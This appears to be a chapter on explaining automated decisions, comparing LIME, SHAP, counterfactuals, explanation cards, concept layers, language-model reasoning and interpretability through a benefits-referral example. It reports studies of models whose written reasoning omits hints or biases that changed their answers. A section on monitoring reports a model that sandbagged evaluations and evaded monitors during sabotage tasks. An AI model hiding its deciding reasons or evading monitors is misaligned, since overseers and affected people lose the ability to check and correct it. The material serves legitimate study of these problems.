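Ribeiro and colleagues warned that a linear copy may not be faithful if the model is highly non-linear even near the case being explained. They suggested measuring how well the copy fits and showing the result to the user. In the benefits example with equal weights, the copy is the additive model from the previous section, which misses every score by 7.5 points. An official who saw that figure would know not to rely much on a 5-point difference between two inputs.

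Even a rough explanation can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether messages came from a newsgroup about Christianity or one about atheism, and it classified 94 per cent of the held-out messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those came from the atheism group. The researchers could see without exact coefficients that the classifier would fail outside this dataset.

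### SHAP: dividing the score among the inputs

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee proposed in 2017, uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for games in which players cooperate. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and divides among them the difference between the claimant's score and the score of a baseline claim. Our baseline claim has L = A = H = 0 and scores 10, leaving 60 points to divide.

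Start from the baseline and switch the inputs to the claimant's values one at a time. The number of points an input adds can depend on the order, because the last 30 points appear only when A and H are both 1:

| Order of switching | L adds | A adds | H adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, A, H | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| L, H, A | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| A, L, H | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A, H, L | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| H, L, A | 20 | 40 | 0 |
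| H, A, L | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Average | 20 | 25 | 15 |

The averages are the Shapley values. The usual formula gives the same result without listing every order:

Φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

- Φⱼ is the Shapley value of input j, and d is the number of inputs.
- The sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain j, including the empty set. |S| is the number of inputs in S.
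- v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the claimant's values and the others have baseline values.
- The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j.

For H, only the sets that contain A contribute. The set {A} gives (1/6) × (50 − 20) = 5 points and the set {L, A} gives (1/3) × (70 − 40) = 10, for a total of 15. With 15 inputs there would be 32,768 sets, so software usually samples them.

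The three values add up to exactly 60, and an official could easily read them as a ranking of the reasons for the referral. We can test that reading by changing one fact at a time:

| Fact set to 0 | Its Shapley value | New score | Still referred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent change of address (A) | 25 | 30 | no |
| Late reports (L) | 20 | 50 | yes |
| Shared household (H) | 15 | 40 | no |

Late reports rank second but do not decide the case. The shared household ranks last, yet without it the office would not refer the claim. Removing it lowers the score by 30 points, twice its Shapley value, because the household and the move contribute those points jointly and SHAP credits half to each.

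SHAP divides the 60 points according to a rule, but the official wants to know which facts lifted the claim over the threshold. A letter that listed Shapley values under the heading "reasons for your referral" would therefore mislead the claimant, even if every number in it was correct.

### Compared with whom?

The values also depend on the baseline. Instead of a claim with three zeros, the office could compare the claimant with someone who has moved, or with an average over many people:

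| Baseline | Baseline score | L | A | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No late reports, no move, no shared household | 10 | 20 | 25 | 15 |
| A move, but no late reports or shared household | 20 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| A shared household, but no late reports or move | 10 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Average of all eight combinations | 32.5 | 10 | 16.25 | 11.25 |

The address has the largest share in one row and none in another. Late reports rank second in the first row and last in the fourth. Every row is correct, since each compares the claimant with somebody different, but an official cannot interpret the shares without knowing the baseline.

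In the second row, the address gets 0 because the claimant and the baseline have both moved. It would be wrong to conclude that the address made no difference, since the claim would score 30 without the move. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, found the same inference in a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials. That study took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on patients' survival.

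SHAP software often uses an average over past cases as its baseline. It keeps some of the claimant's facts and fills in the rest from other people's files, even if no one has the resulting combination. The claimant's explanation can therefore be affected by the score for a person who doesn't exist.

### Counterfactual explanations

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017. If x is the case and c(x) is the decision, the ideal counterfactual is x + v, where v is the smallest change for which

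c(x + v) ≠ c(x)

Either of two equally small changes would keep the office from referring the benefits claimant. The claim would score 30 without the move and 40 without the shared household. Changing only L would not prevent the referral, so no smallest counterfactual mentions late reports. These counterfactuals are a better guide than the Shapley values to which facts decided the referral.

But the office might report only one of the two counterfactuals. A claimant whose "move" was a corrected street name needs the one about the address, and the other wouldn't help. With three inputs the office can easily list both, but a model with hundreds of inputs may have too many counterfactuals to list. Someone also has to decide what counts as the "smallest" change, for example whether a year of age is a bigger change than £1,000 of income.

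Most software searches near the case until it finds some point with a different decision, rather than finding the smallest change that would alter the decision. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call the result a "weak" counterfactual, as opposed to a "strong" one, which guarantees that no smaller change would alter the decision. The weak counterfactual "We would not have referred your claim if you had reported on time and had not moved" is true, but it suggests that reporting on time would have helped.

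### One set of decisions, several explanations

Suppose that in the office's district everyone who has recently moved also shares a household, and nobody else does. Then A and H are equal in every file, and these three models give every real claimant the same score:

| Model | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of H |
|---|---|---|
| 10 + 20L + 10A + 30AH | 25 | 15 |
| 10 + 20L + 40A | 40 | 0 |
| 10 + 20L + 40H | 0 | 40 |

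The shares are for our claimant with the all-zero baseline. Retraining the model might, by chance, replace the second formula with the third. No decision would change, but the office would start telling people that their household mattered and their address did not. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a short, computer-checked proof that this conflict is unavoidable when inputs are correlated. If two equally good models rank A and H in opposite orders, a faithful ranking has to change with the model. The office could avoid giving conflicting explanations by reporting that its data cannot separate the two facts.

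A provider could also choose the third formula on purpose, to keep the address out of its explanations. More generally, Günther and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers manipulated explanations. LIME and SHAP run the model on artificial cases, so a provider can alter the explanation by changing how the model treats cases that never occur, while leaving real decisions as they are. Günther and colleagues also cite evidence that such explanations are hard to check afterwards.

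A provider may not need to alter the model. Different techniques often give very different explanations of the same output, and so do different settings of one technique, as the two values of σ did for LIME. The provider can therefore try several and send the most harmless explanation, as with training data attribution. An authority could prevent this by requiring providers to commit to a technique, baseline and settings before they see any cases.

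LIME's explanations can also vary by chance between two runs on the same claim, because it samples its altered copies. Ribeiro and colleagues thought that weighting the copies made LIME fairly robust to this sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found sources of uncertainty in LIME and says users should not overlook them. An official can run LIME several times and disregard any ranking that changes between runs. Repeated runs will not expose a bad choice of σ, because it affects every run in the same way.

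### Why an attribution may not predict the model's behaviour

An office might try to improve SHAP by applying it to the decision (1 for a referral, 0 for none) instead of the score. With the all-zero baseline, the shares are then A ½, H ½ and L 0, so late reports no longer appear to matter. But a different model, which refers anyone who has moved or shares a household, gives our claimant the same shares. Correcting the address would cancel the referral under the original model but not under this one, and the claimant cannot tell from the shares which model the office uses.

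Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for techniques that are "complete" and "linear". In a complete technique, the shares add up to the case's score minus the average score of the baseline. A linear technique, when applied to an additive model, gives each input the share it would get if its own curve were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, which is often used with neural networks.

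The theorem concerns questions such as whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower a score. A user who answers from the attribution alone has some chance of saying "raise" when that is correct, and some chance of saying "lower" when that is correct. If each chance is measured on the model where it is lowest, the theorem shows that the two add up to at most 1. By this measure the user can do no better than by tossing a coin, which gives ½ + ½.

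The proof is easiest to follow with a single input. Suppose a model scores people by their rent, gives one tenant a 60, and gives slightly higher scores for slightly higher rents. Because SHAP is complete, the attribution for rent must be 60 minus the average baseline score. That average can change without any change to the scores near this tenant's rent, if the model scores people with very different rents differently. If the average becomes 40, the attribution is +20, and if it becomes 80, the attribution is −20. The same is possible for a model whose score falls as rent rises, so an attribution of +20 doesn't show whether a slightly higher rent would raise or lower the tenant's score. Linearity extends the argument to many inputs, because one can construct models that respond to only one of them.

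The theorem applies only when the inputs can take more than a few values, the baseline includes cases unlike the one being explained, and the family of models is flexible enough to behave differently away from that case. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough. The theorem doesn't cover the benefits formula, which has yes-or-no inputs, or purely linear models.

It is also a worst-case result, showing that misleading models exist, though training might rarely produce them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each and asked whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. They found the true answers by running the networks with the input moved up and down by as much as 10 per cent of its range.

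SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. LIME and other techniques that use only the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no technique did much better than guessing on images. These results count against using SHAP values to tell people what would happen if their circumstances changed. They do not show that SHAP is useless for finding a suspicious input, because the tests covered only small networks and two narrow tasks.

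Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering such questions by running the model on changed inputs. This can take many runs. In one example, a user wants to know whether changing any of ten inputs by 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent. If the output cannot change faster than a known limit, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect such a change more than 90 per cent of the time, without false alarms. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs. But an official who wants to know whether a corrected address would cancel a referral needs only one run. For that purpose, a screen that lets the official change an input and recalculate the score is more useful than a chart of attributions.

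### When an explanation rules nothing out

Günther and colleagues look at the problem from the recipient's side. Suppose an official knows a claim's score and what kind of model produced it, for example a decision tree with at most three questions in a row. Many models of that kind could have produced the score, and a useful explanation should narrow them down.

It is not enough to rule out a few odd candidates, so Günther and colleagues measure how flexible the remaining models are. They use Rademacher complexity, which is the ability of a family F to match random labels:

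Rₙ(F) = E [ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

Here x₁ to xₙ are randomly drawn cases, each σᵢ is +1 or −1 at random, and E is the average over these draws. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, which the family may approach without reaching.) An explanation is "informative" if the family of models that match both the score and the explanation has lower complexity than the family that matches the score alone. By this definition, an explanation that only repeats the score is uninformative, even though it is perfectly faithful.

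| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, which LIME approximates | any differentiable function | the gradient is limited in size and changes slowly |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
| Weak counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree's depth is limited |
| Strong counterfactual | (informative for both families) | always, for trees and continuous functions |

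A weak counterfactual gives the decision for one additional point. A tree of unlimited depth can give the required decision there and still match any labels at n other points, so the explanation does not reduce the tree's flexibility. A strong counterfactual fixes the decision for every case within a certain distance, so the model can no longer match random labels there.

A case's SHAP values depend only on the model's overall average and on its output for points that share at least one input value with the case. A deep tree can match random labels inside regions so small that they avoid all those points and barely affect the average. Even additive models built from deep trees can do this. Their Shapley values correctly give the height of each curve at the claimant's values, relative to the curve's average, but the curves could jump anywhere else.

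An uninformative explanation can therefore still be true. A weak counterfactual for a corrected address gives the model's decision on the corrected record, which may be all the claimant needs to object to the mistake. The theorem matters to people who want to generalise, such as an applicant planning for next year or an auditor studying how the model treats shared households. Collecting more of these explanations does not help them. Günther and colleagues point out that any number of uninformative explanations remains uninformative.

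Even if nobody uses a tree of unlimited depth and real models are more regular, Günther and colleagues would argue that the recipient cannot know this unless the provider says so. A provider can often state such a limit easily, but Günther and colleagues' positive result for SHAP is about a single shallow tree and does not directly cover a sum of a thousand trees.

They conclude that it is hard to imagine explanations of this kind, in their current form, being appropriate under the EU's AI Act. The mathematics does not prove this, because a person may have a right to an explanation of one decision without a right to learn how the model treats others. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* also argues that such explanations can at most reveal an error somewhere near a person's case, and that this is not sufficient grounds to overturn the decision.

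### Explanation Cards

Some of the same researchers have since proposed that providers make these explanations more useful by attaching a card to each one. The card would list, in ordinary language, which conclusions the recipient can and cannot validly draw from the explanation (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*).

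In their first example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank gives her a counterfactual explanation, which is that she should raise her balance to $14,000. She plans to earn $5,000 more a year and save it for two years. By then she will be 34 and have a higher income, so her new application will differ from the counterfactual in age and income. She is assuming that these differences won't matter and that saving more than $14,000 wouldn't hurt. Either assumption can be wrong if the model is complicated.

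The card for counterfactuals addresses this with a region of stability. For a counterfactual x_C, this is a range for every input, from a lower limit l to an upper limit u, such that the model gives the favourable decision to every case x with

l < x < u

and x_C itself lies inside the region. Some of the limits may be infinite. If the bank's region included ages 30 to 40 and any balance above $13,000, the applicant could safely take two years to save.

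Günther and colleagues produced such a card from German credit data for an applicant with no savings. According to the card, the applicant should save 100 marks, which is guaranteed to work as long as the savings stay above that amount and the applicant does not open a current account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or more dependants might. An ordinary counterfactual would have left out the current account, and an applicant might well open one while trying to save.

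Without the move, no combination of the other two facts brings the benefits claimant's score above 30. The office could therefore write on a simple card that it would not have referred the claim if the claimant had not moved, whatever their household or reporting record.

The loan card was easy to calculate because the model was a single decision tree. Each path through a tree ends in a region where every case gets the same prediction, so the researchers could read the limits directly from the tree. For a neural network, the provider would have to prove that no case in the region leads to a refusal, which testing many cases would not do. The example shows how a card might look, but not that providers can make one for the models where one is most needed.

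In the second example, a doctor uses a model that predicts heart disease. The patient is 43, and the SHAP value for age is −0.22. Other patients of about that age have similar values, and a 53-year-old has a value of zero. The doctor might conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older. Günther and colleagues show that this can be wrong. In one case, the SHAP value for age rose with age across similar patients, but the patient's own predicted risk fell when the researchers increased only the age. The SHAP values for other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, may also change with age, and a chart of the values for age doesn't show those changes. In a less regular model, some patients had positive values for age while others of almost the same age had negative ones.

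The doctor's reading would be valid if the model were additive, because each input's share would then depend only on that input. Few complex models are additive everywhere, so Günther and colleagues ask whether a model is nearly additive in a region around the patient. For each input j they measure how much its SHAP value Φⱼ still varies among people with the same value Xⱼ. If this remaining variance is at most ε on average for each of the d inputs, an additive model g exists for which

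average of (f − g)² ≤ d²ε

We can apply this to the benefits formula, with all eight combinations equally common and their average as the baseline. The remaining variance is 0 for L and 14.06 for both A and H, so ε is 14.06 and the bound is 9 × 14.06 = 126.6. This guarantees a typical error of at most about 11.3 points, compared with the best additive model's actual error of 7.5 points, which we found earlier. With 15 inputs, the factor d² would be 225, and the guarantee would be weak unless ε was tiny.

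The doctor can use the card without understanding this formula. It plots the SHAP values of the 50 most similar patients and adds two dotted lines, which show the largest and smallest change in the prediction when the researchers vary only each patient's age. The doctor can read the plot as the effect of age on the prediction if the lines are close together, but the card includes a warning that this reading is invalid if they are far apart. The lines would be far apart for the benefits formula, because removing a move lowers the score by 10 points for some claimants and by 40 for others.

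The lines come from those 50 patients, so they may not hold for everyone in the region. Patients described as "similar" can also differ widely in age. In one card, the region covers men aged 29 to 62. The researchers do not say how far apart the lines must be before the doctor should ignore the plot.

Their theorems guarantee that a counterfactual with a region of stability is informative in the 2025 sense. The same is true of SHAP values if the provider states how much they vary within a region and the variation is small enough. But this condition is weak. For a predicted risk of 0.7, the permitted variations of all the SHAP values can total 0.65. Similar patients could then have predicted risks anywhere from 0.05 to 1, and the explanation would still count as informative. A region of stability may also be too small for any applicant to stay inside. The card would show this, but the applicant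 would still have no usable advice.

Nobody has yet reported testing these cards on loan applicants or doctors. Günther and colleagues leave such studies to future work, although they cite a 2024 experiment by Peter VanNostrand and colleagues in which counterfactuals that covered a region were easier for people to understand. They also suggest that the cards could help providers and deployers meet Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act, but no court has considered this legal argument.

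A card has one practical advantage over a bare attribution, because others can disprove its claim. If a bank promises a loan to everyone within certain limits, a single refusal within those limits shows that the card was wrong.

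## Explaining neural networks and language models

LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals vary a neural network's inputs without examining its internal computation. To get closer to that computation, developers have built named concepts into networks and had language models write out their reasons, and researchers have directly examined the activity inside networks.

### Why the weights are not the criteria

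A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes on the total, often after replacing a negative total with zero. A single such unit is enough to reproduce the benefits formula:

f = 10 + 20L + 10A + 30 × max(0, A + H − 1)

The unit max(0, A + H − 1) equals 1 if the claimant has moved and shares a household, and 0 otherwise. But training could just as well produce

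f = 10 + 20L + 40A − 30 × max(0, A − H)

This network gives the same score as the previous one for each of the eight combinations of inputs, but the weight on A is 40 instead of 10, and the unit is active only for movers who do not share a household. An official who tried to work out the office's policy from each network's weights would describe two different policies. With three inputs, the official could write out all the scores and see that they match, but nobody can do that for a network with billions of weights.

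A language model takes text as its input, rather than a separate input for each factor. It splits the text into tokens, turns each into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers, which update each token's list using information from the tokens before it. The model then produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the model recommends an investigation, those words were a likely continuation of the prompt. The prompt is all the text the model receives, including the office's instructions, the claimant's letters and any notes by colleagues. The decision criteria therefore depend on the prompt as well as the weights, so two offices that use the same model may apply different criteria.

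### Driving decisions that pass through named concepts

One way to get readable criteria from a network is to make its decisions pass through them. Researchers at MIT and the self-driving car company Motional did this with the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, and *Nature* published their study in September 2026. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, the preprint of that study, started from a planner that had learned from 80 hours of expert human driving. It summarises the scene around the car as a list of numbers h and generates several possible trajectories τ. It then gives each trajectory a reward r for how closely it resembles what a human driver would do, and the car follows the one with the highest reward:

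r = R(E(h, τ))

Here E is the part of the network that combines the scene with the trajectory, and R is the final layer. The researchers replaced R with two new parts:

r′ = R′(C(E(h, τ)))

C is a concept classifier that gives a probability for each of several concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". R′ calculates the reward from these probabilities alone. The researchers trained C on labelled scenes, trained R′ to choose the same trajectories as the original planner, and left the rest of the network unchanged. In simulations, the car's driving performance changed by less than 1 per cent.

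A display in the car showed the safety driver the probabilities. On a test site, the car kept stopping next to a traffic cone, and the driver thought the cone was the reason. The display instead showed a rising probability for "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was ahead. The team removed the cone, and the car stopped in the same place again. When the car stopped unexpectedly at a pick-up zone, the driver blamed the zone, but the display pointed to parked cars nearby. The driver moved the car away from them, and it set off.

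In a third test, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, but the probability for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. The driver noticed this and began to approach the cyclist more slowly. Later analysis showed that the car's sensors had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable input about cyclists and had chosen trajectories that would have hit them. A separate rule-based safety system had stopped the car, so someone who judged the planner only by the car's behaviour would have trusted it more with every test.

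The low reading alone could not prove this. Centrum.cz, a Czech news site, reports that the classifier was worse at recognising the bicycle concept than other concepts, so the display gave the driver a reason for caution, but the engineers still had to find out what was wrong. Motional's own account, *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), adds that the tests used an earlier, experimental planner with notable gaps.

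Kenny and colleagues then showed simulated versions of the three events to 120 people online. One group saw CW-Net's explanations and the other saw generic ones. Both rated how strongly they agreed with the driver's first, mistaken belief. Average agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 with the generic ones, a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations.

These ratings show that people gave up a wrong belief, not that they could predict what the car would do. The ratings might also have fallen if the display had been wrong but convincing, because participants had no cone they could move to check it. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that explanations significantly improved people's predictions in larger online studies with driving situations from Las Vegas, but it does not state by how much. According to Centrum.cz, the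 explanations helped most when the car's behaviour contradicted people's first intuition.

How much a concept layer explains depends on whether each concept's name matches what the concept responds to. In the preprint, the classifier found 77 per cent of the scenes that had a given label, but only 23 per cent of its detections were correct. A false detection of a stopped vehicle can still be a faithful explanation, because the detection did make the car stop. But a concept that is active in so many scenes without its label must also respond to something else, so its name describes only part of what R′ receives. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net cannot explain why it classified a scene as having a stopped vehicle.

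The system is some way from everyday use. The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that the researchers' project page describes it as a proof of concept, tested in a few scenarios with one type of planner, and says drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities. Several of the researchers have ties to Motional, and they have declared a patent application.

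The benefits office could use the same design for a network that reads claimants' letters. Suppose the network estimates a probability of 0.92 that our claimant has moved, and the final layer is the benefits formula. With L = H = 1, the score is 10 + 20 + 0.92 × (10 + 30) = 66.8. An official who finds that the letter is about the claimant's sister can change 0.92 to 0, and the score falls to 30. However, the supplier has to build the concept layer, choose its concepts and find labelled letters to train it on. The office cannot add a concept layer to a language model it rents, because it has no access to the inside of the model.

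### Asking a language model for its reasons

An office that rents a model can ask it for reasons. If the office asks after the decision, the model generates the answer as new text, in the same way as any other. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave five models 80 scenarios from hiring, medicine, credit and law. Each scenario stated the outcome, such as a rejected loan, and the models only had to justify it. Veldanda then asked the same models to justify the opposite outcome in each scenario. They produced a text in 396 of 400 cases, and the other four failed for technical reasons. Since the models had not made any of these decisions, their reasons could not describe how a decision was made.

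Veldanda mainly wanted to know whether such explanations differ between demographic groups. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in a person's name or another sign of gender, race, age or religion. The two explanations in a pair differed by 30 words on average, and Veldanda reports highly significant differences on all eight measures, which included tone, hedging and reading difficulty. But these tests didn't take into account which group scored higher on each measure, and two texts from a language model nearly always differ a little. The study had no pairs in which both people belonged to the same group, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to the group.

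Veldanda also made 25 comparisons that took direction into account. Four were significant, where chance alone would produce about one. Women received explanations that were 17 words longer than men's and contained more separate reasons. Muslims received fewer separate reasons than Christians, in slightly harder language, but this result comes from only eight scenarios. Veldanda told the two models with the largest differences to ignore personal characteristics or to treat everyone equally, and found no significant change in length or tone. No human readers judged whether the explanations were worse. An office could run a more informative version of this test on its own letters by adding pairs of names from the same group.

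### Reasoning written before the answer

Many current language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text has a stronger claim to explain the answer because each new word depends on the words already written. For example, a model that adds up a claimant's income line by line can use its earlier sums. But the network computes every word through all its layers, and something in the prompt can affect that computation without appearing in the written reasoning.

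Researchers look for such influences by changing one thing and comparing the results. In a hint test, they ask a multiple-choice question and then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint's influence. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned this influence in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

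*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six types of hint. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought in 39.7 per cent of its influenced answers, the lowest share, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9 per cent, the highest. A model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did. For hints that encouraged a model to agree with somebody, the share was 53.9 per cent, which should worry an office whose files contain colleagues' opinions.

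By a keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of the final answers, which are the part most officials read. Young suggests that the models suppress this information in their answers. A simpler explanation is that answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, an office that stores only the final answer loses most of the evidence that a hint had an effect.

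These percentages are approximate because they depend on judgements about whether a text acknowledges a hint. Young reports that three automated methods of judging the same 10,276 cases gave overall results that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The results also depend on the type of hint. Young cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

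Exam questions with planted hints also differ greatly from decisions about people. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. They made two versions of each application that differed in one attribute, such as religion, and asked the model to decide on both. Chance alone should change about as many decisions in one direction as in the other, so the researchers counted the pairs that changed each way. They called an attribute an "unverbalized bias" if the counts differed significantly and the model cited the attribute in at most 30 per cent of the pairs where the decision changed.

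The benefits office could do the same with 500 claims, each with and without a sentence about a shared household. Suppose adding the sentence causes 40 referrals and prevents 10. If it had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 40,000 tests. The official would then know that the sentence affects referrals in general, but not whether it decided a particular claim.

In one of the loan tests, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than other applicants with identical finances. It mentioned religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision changed, and that figure includes remarks that religion was irrelevant. In one pair, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Both explanations refer to a real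 figure in the file, so an official who saw only one of them would have had little reason to object.

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect, fair or not. In the hiring test, most effects they found were between 3 and 5 percentage points, and they often favoured women or applicants with names associated with Black Americans. One model favoured applicants who spoke better Spanish, which might be justified for some jobs. Nobody can ask whether an effect is justified if the model's reasons leave out the factor behind it.

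Looking for prejudiced remarks in a model's reasoning does not solve this problem. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in the reasoning and outputs of five models. In most cases the correlation between the two was below 0.6. Even a correlation of 0.6 would leave nearly two thirds of the variation in output bias unexplained by bias in the reasoning.

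### Monitoring and GPT-6 Astra

AI companies also use software to scan chains of thought for signs that a model is planning something harmful. This can work even if the text is incomplete, because one revealing sentence can be enough. Incomplete text may not be enough for a claimant, who needs the reason that decided the case.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. In OpenAI's tests, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the model's technical documentation as reporting a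 "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI also found that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, and saw no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. OpenAI therefore thinks the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that require little reasoning. But deciding whether a short benefits file deserves a closer look may be such a task. A model that can reach a recommendation without writing much down has less need to write down the deciding factor.

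Future designs may make the text even less informative. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI used looped Transformers in Astra. This design runs some of the network's layers repeatedly, so the network can do more computation before it writes the next word. The safety experts Fortune quotes feared that other companies would extend the technique until people could no longer follow models' reasoning at all, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra's reasoning harder to monitor. One of the experts, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

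### Looking inside the network

A model's text may omit what influenced it, so researchers try to find the influence in the network itself. They look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognisable, and for circuits, which are chains of features that lead from the prompt to the output. They check their interpretation by changing the activity and observing whether the output changes as expected.

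In the first of our two small networks, the unit max(0, A + H − 1) is a feature for movers in shared households. Setting it to 0 lowers our claimant's score from 70 to 40, which confirms that the combination added 30 points. In the second network, the unit max(0, A − H) is already 0 for this claimant, so setting it to 0 changes nothing. An auditor who tested only active units might conclude that the second network ignores shared households, although it gives every claimant the same score as the first. An internal explanation describes one way of computing a decision, so the absence of an expected feature is weak evidence that a network ignores the corresponding information.

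Large networks are harder to analyse because a unit often responds to several unrelated things, and an idea may involve many units. A common technique is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the units' activity as a combination of a few patterns from a large collection. Researchers choose a name for each pattern by looking at the texts that activate it, so the names are interpretations and may be wrong.

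In March 2025, Anthropic published an analysis of this kind for its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". In another case, the model added 36 and 59 along two paths, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, it described the school method of carrying the one, which is a correct way to add the numbers but not the one it had used.

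Anthropic reported that its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and that even these analyses captured only part of the model's computation. The prompts were also far shorter than a benefits file. An official therefore could not count on the method to explain how a model handled a particular claim, even with help from Anthropic's researchers.

Researchers disagree about how much influence this work has had outside their own field. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability research should enable people to make concrete decisions they would not otherwise have made, and they give examples where it already has. Developers have used findings about where networks store facts to change those facts without retraining the whole model, and Anthropic examined a Claude model's internal activity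 as part of a safety audit.

They also explain why such examples are rare. Most methods require access to a model's weights and internal activity, which companies usually keep secret for their most powerful models, and anyone applying the methods has to know both the network and specialised software. Many studies examine how a model chooses a single next word, but users receive long texts. Of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on practical uses, 21.8 per cent were judged not actionable enough by at least one reviewer. Orgad and colleagues also cite a benchmark in which two simpler methods, prompts and further training, often changed a model's behaviour more effectively than internal interventions did.

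Orgad and colleagues answer that the field needs better ways to judge success, since partial insight can still rule out a hypothesis about why a model fails. That is a good argument for developers, who can test the hypothesis and repair the model. It is weaker for an official, who may learn that "layers 7 and 9 interact together", the paper's example of what current methods provide, and still not know whether the model took the address into account. An auditor with access to the weights could help, and might find a feature for nationality that the model infers from names, reduce its activity and measure whether recommendations change. The official would then need only the result of that test.

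### Records an official can check

Suppose the benefits office gives a rented language model our claimant's file and asks whether to investigate. The file contains an investigator's old note about a tip-off and the address record with the corrected street name. The model's output recommends an investigation, gives "inconsistent address information" as the reason, and does not mention the note.

The model has no concept layer for the official to correct, and its supplier keeps the weights. The official does have the written reason, and can treat it as a claim about the file instead of an account of what the model computed. Several records then allow checks that do not depend on the model's own account:

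| Record | What an official can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Source documents, with the passage cited for each fact | Whether the passage exists and supports the fact | Whether that fact influenced the recommendation |
| The complete prompt, including standing instructions and colleagues' notes | What information and instructions the model received | Which parts had an effect |
| Model version and settings | Whether two cases went through the same system | How that version reaches its outputs |
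| Tool calls, with the time, the query and the result | Whether a search took place and what it returned | Whether the model used the result correctly |
| The model's draft and the official's final text | What the official changed | Why the official accepted the rest |

A tool call is a request from the model to another program, for example to look up an address in a register. If the draft cites the register as evidence of a move, the official can check whether the log contains the register search and whether the result shows a move or a correction. The program that carries out the search has to write the log, because asking the model afterwards what it looked up only produces more generated text.

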